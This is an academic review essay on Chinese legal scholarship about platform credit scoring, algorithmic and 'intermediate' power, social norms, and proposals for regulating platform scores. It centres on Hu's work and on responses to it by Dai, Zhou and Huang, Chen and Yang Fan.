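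Zhou and Huang cite the article for the claim that code, or architecture, has become the main force that constrains and protects people online. That sounds more like Hu's 2018 work than his 2019 subtitle. Later in the same paragraph, they compare official credit records, which depend on court judgments and penalties, with commercial scores that track over a hundred million users and change in real time. They don't cite Hu for this comparison, although it is his subject.

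The other three papers cite different work by Hu. Yang Fan cites two papers, from 2020 and 2021. Song and Zhao (2024) survey six years of scholarship in *中国数字法学研究的奠基与深拓（2018-2023）* ("The Foundation and Expansion of Digital Law Research in China") and, of Hu's work, cite only his 2022 paper on property in data. Dai cites papers from 2017 and 2018.

The article also competed with many others on the same subject. Sun and Xiao (2024), in *How Digital Power Shapes the Rule of Law*, count more than 50 articles on "algorithmic power" in China's main academic database since 2018. They prefer the broader term "digital power" because much of what matters lies outside the algorithm. For instance, an engineer can make a surveillance program accurate but can't decide which street corner it should monitor.

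### Norms that platforms don't control

Dai's "Rediscovering Social Norms" is surprisingly close to Hu's article, but neither should be read as a reply to the other, since Dai's appeared in February 2019 and Hu's in the first issue of the same year's *交大法学*. Dai takes the idea that platforms have built a power structure out of identity checks, tracking and scoring from one of Hu's 2018 papers. Dai adds that this structure helps norms to form, and makes them more stable and more widely applicable than the norms of older chat rooms and blogs. This is roughly the connection between scoring and norms that Hu's subtitle refers to.

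Dai is more precise about how norms affect people. People may internalise a norm, so that they feel ashamed when they break it. They may follow it because others reward or punish them, for example by respecting them or refusing to deal with them again. They may also learn from it what others are likely to do and how others will interpret their own conduct. Ratings clearly provide rewards and punishments, and some information, but it is much less obvious that they produce shame. A driver who is polite only to get good ratings will presumably stop being polite when the ratings stop, so a platform could keep a norm going for years without anyone coming to believe in it.

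Most of Dai's paper is about what this means for law. Lawmakers may step in because a norm is missing, as with personal data, where for about two decades neither law nor custom did much to restrain Chinese internet companies. They may also want to suppress a norm. In 2009 a Beijing court ruled against "human flesh searches", in which Chinese internet users tracked down and shamed strangers who had behaved badly, but the practice continued. Or lawmakers may want to strengthen a norm they like. The right to return online purchases within seven days without giving a reason began as a practice on some platforms, then became part of consumer law.

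Dai disagrees with Hu about the platform's own rules. These mostly come from the top, so Dai compares them to a firm's internal management and distinguishes them from norms, which users can form among themselves and sometimes turn against the company. The best example is Didi's carpooling service, which the company designed to encourage drivers and passengers to socialise. Didi used passengers' personal information for this purpose, while city passengers were coming to expect more privacy. After at least two serious attacks became public in 2018, there was an outcry, the transport authorities began to take an interest, and Didi took the whole service offline.

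Scoring did not bring that about. The passengers' norm had developed outside the platform's system of rewards, and it was stronger than the platform's rule. Hu's argument fits the case only if scoring reproduces some norms and leaves others alone. But Dai expects companies and governments to try to influence those other norms, since both can gain from public support and now have algorithms to help them.

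Dai also sees a difficulty for any authority that wants to absorb norms completely. Norms keep changing, and governments learn what people currently expect by watching them, so replacing norms with official rules removes that source of information. Dai thinks this helps explain why local governments' attempts to build complete reputation systems from scratch had not produced a notable success by 2019. Platforms may have less difficulty, because they ask customers for a new opinion after every ride or purchase.

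### Does the power belong to anyone?

Zhou and Huang think that the usual division between public and private power fails in several ways. It focuses on who holds power, when much of the control comes from technology, data and algorithms that run continuously. It assumes there is an identifiable organisation that the law can restrain. It also ties power too closely to the state, leaving out guilds, clans and religious authorities.

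Zhou and Huang take the phrase "third realm" from the historian Philip Huang, who studied how people settled civil disputes under the Qing dynasty. He found that most people dealt with the state somewhere between the informal community and the formal court. Zhou and Huang apply the phrase to a social space that has grown out of the mixing of public and private life and runs on data and platform rules. They call power in this space "intermediate power" (中间权力) and treat it as the latest stage in a long history, after the authority of early communities and the public power of states.

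Zhou and Huang's main example is a housing compound where the face-recognition gate stops admitting residents who owe management fees. Nobody gives an order or serves a legal document. They conclude that the technical system itself is exercising power, rather than the government or the management company.

This seems wrong, or at least unhelpful. Somebody connected the list of unpaid fees to the gate and could easily disconnect it. Chen handles such cases better by treating an algorithm as the platform's agent, so a company can't escape responsibility by blaming its software. Chen also distinguishes three reasons why outsiders can't understand an algorithm: the company may keep it secret, most people can't read code, and some machine learning is hard for anyone to interpret. In 2023 Chen judged that secrecy and the public's lack of expertise caused most of the problem, and that operators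 used the mystery to avoid scrutiny. Hu agrees with Chen on this. In his 2018 account of Didi, designers deliberately hid trip details from drivers.

Zhou and Huang disagree with Hu more sharply about norms. They write that order in the third realm depends on technical systems adjusting to feedback, and does not come directly from habit, command or contract. Like Hu, they have a theory of reproduction, but theirs is about the reproduction of power. Every interaction leaves data, the data improve the algorithm, and the improved algorithm has more control over the next interaction.

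Zhou and Huang also discuss food delivery, which shows how the two kinds of reproduction might work together. The platform promises lunch at a particular minute. If couriers hurry to meet that time, the program may use their records to shorten its estimate for the trip, and the next deadline will be tighter. Meanwhile, customers get used to the shorter wait and start complaining about deliveries they would once have called quick, a change that a theory without habit would miss. The platform's control has grown, as Zhou and Huang would expect, and so has a norm of punctuality, as Hu would expect.

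Zhou and Huang concede that "intermediate power" is a descriptive term that does not yet directly affect anyone's rights or duties. They want to match it with "intermediate rights" and "intermediate duties", and to test digital power against existing legal standards such as proportionality, due process and equality. These standards are sensible enough, but the old question of who is in charge is more useful to a resident who is stuck outside the gate and needs to know whom to complain to.

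### Two remedies that pull apart

Critics of secret platform scoring write about the same subject as Hu, but that doesn't mean they are responding to him. The "Secret Autonomy" paper traces the problem to a conflict of interests, because a company runs the score for its own benefit while the score serves a public function. Undisclosed standards make people anxious about their credit, and existing remedies don't help much because platforms fail to govern themselves, private lawsuits are inefficient, and public supervision is missing.

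The paper proposes joint governance, laws that build a sound order for scoring, and regulation that uses information as its main tool. On liability, it favours limiting the qualifications of market participants who break the rules. A scoring company would presumably lose some of its freedom to score, which might deter it more than having to compensate one user.

Yang Fan starts instead from the complaint that China's rules on personal credit, which grew up around bank lending, suit platforms badly. One rule bars companies from collecting more information than they need, but almost any information may be useful for scoring. Another requires credit agencies to be independent. The central bank has therefore made platform groups put their scoring businesses into separate companies, but these companies still get their data and technology from the groups.

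Yang Fan's solution is a pyramid in which regulators use the mildest method that works and keep direct commands for finance.

| Level | Who makes the rules | What the state does |
|---|---|---|
| Top (finance only) | The state | Gives orders and punishes breaches |
| Upper middle | Regulators, with room to negotiate | Controls market entry, reviews compliance, summons companies for talks, adjusts taxes and spending |
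| Lower middle | Industry and other social bodies | Fixes who may act, with what powers and by what procedure |
| Bottom | Platforms | Applies general law on competition, data trading and liability, and lets people sue |

Outside finance, the law would mainly maintain a fair and stable space where platforms, users and officials can argue about the rules. Yang Fan hopes this would let different kinds of rules coexist, whereas current policy is to turn them all into credit law.

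The bottom level is the weak one because it relies on platforms to govern themselves, which "Secret Autonomy" argues they fail to do, and on individuals to sue when this goes wrong. Yang Fan's own search of judgments suggests that individuals seldom sue and hardly ever win. Competition between scores doesn't solve this. Yang Fan points out that Alibaba, JD.com, Meituan and Didi all have their own scores, and takes this as a sign that credit scoring is no longer a natural monopoly. But it is lenders who can choose among these scores, and a person with a low score usually can't make a lender use a different one.

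Yang Jianxun's *On the Inclusive and Prudent Regulation of Platform Personal Credit Scores* proposes classifying platform scores case by case, which looks like a reasonable compromise. A score could stay near the bottom of the pyramid when it only waives the deposit on a rented bicycle, but move to the top when a bank uses it to refuse a loan.

### From scoring to production

Hu's later papers go in another direction. Their abstracts, which outline the argument but may not give every step, do not mention scoring.

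Hu (2021), in *刷脸：身份制度、个人信息与法律规制* ("Shua Lian: Identity System, Personal Information and Regulation"), discusses accounts, the part of his 2018 mechanism that comes before data and scores. *Shua lian*, literally "swiping one's face", is the everyday Chinese term for using face recognition. Hu treats it as a legal system of identity. People have always recognised one another by their faces, and now a face can also open an account that gives access to cyberspace.

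Hu describes a move from distributed to centralised authentication, and says that identifying information is being separated from the object that used to carry it. A hotel receptionist and a bank clerk used to compare a face with an identity card, each with some room for judgement. A central system can return the same result at both counters without the card. Hu's main worry is that the systems behind the scan can automatically combine a person's information and then use it to discriminate.

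This strengthens the 2019 argument, though Hu doesn't make the connection in the abstract. A score has little power over people who can abandon it. A seller with terrible ratings might close the shop and open another under a new name, but not if the new account requires the same face. This also explains the compound gate better than Zhou and Huang do. The face opens an account, the account records a debt, and whoever runs the account decides the consequences of that debt.

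By 2023 Hu was writing about algorithms mainly as part of production. In "Recommendation Algorithm as Rule", he argues that algorithms support the flow of factors of production, such as labour and information, and help keep order in the markets where these circulate. He divides algorithms into productive and auxiliary ones, and considers the auxiliary ones closer to public infrastructure. As platforms become more complicated and the law makes them responsible for more, people increasingly need their algorithms to work like rules.

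The 2019 subtitle used the word "norms" (规范), while the 2023 title used "rules" (规则). The change may be smaller than it looks in English. Chinese lawyers use 规范 for legal rules as well as social norms, and Yang Fan applies it to statutes, policy documents and platform rules. Dai writes 社会规范, "social norms", to specify the informal kind. Hu's subtitle has only 规范, so he may have been thinking partly of platform rules from the start. Still, in the 2023 abstract market order has taken over the role that norms seemed to play, and the customer whose approval or disapproval matters so much to a theory of ratings has no obvious place.

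Hu (2024) then extends the approach to property in *相变：生产方式如何塑造财产规则* ("Phase Transformation: How the Mode of Production Shapes the Property Rules"). Scholars had been debating whether the law should recognise property in data, accounts or virtual goods. Hu replies that such rights appear when outside conditions are ripe, because people with an interest at stake then demand them and the law confirms the result. Scholars' recommendations don't create them. Hu also argues that property rules can't become established if they go against the order of production.

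Hu argues that when production changes greatly, the law has to break old rules so that resources can move cheaply beyond the production processes that used to contain them, and set up new rules about who may keep and use what. This is recognisably Hu's 2016 idea of the "illicit rise", expanded from a history of Chinese internet companies into a general theory of property.

A legal right to take ratings to another platform would make it easier for sellers to leave, but Hu's theory implies that good arguments for such a right would achieve little until enough businesses needed ratings to move. He may be right. Chen notes that China's Personal Information Protection Law already gives people a right to transfer their personal information. A fair test of Hu's theory would be to see how many sellers have managed to use that right for their ratings. Without such tests the theory is too hard to disprove,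 since Hu could say of any law that it survived because it suited production or failed because it came too early.

His Routledge book, *Dynamics in Chinese Digital Commons*, has the same priorities. Hu has kept the Marxist framework of 2018 and 2019 and the view that companies and the state govern through the same technical systems. He has worked out the account in more detail, and now focuses more on how a platform keeps resources moving than on how it gets people to behave. He seems to have dropped scoring and the reproduction of norms, the most distinctive parts of the 2019 title. He may have thought he had said enough about them.

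A profile of Hu on the site RegHorizon describes his current interest as how AI "as productive organization" affects the legal system. This fits the papers of 2023 and 2024 well. The phrase suggests that he sees AI more as a way of arranging work, like a factory or a platform, than as a tool that a company owns. The profile doesn't give his conclusions. A system that hands out work has to choose who gets it, and ride-hailing and delivery platforms have often used ratings to do this, so the subject could easily lead him back to scoring.
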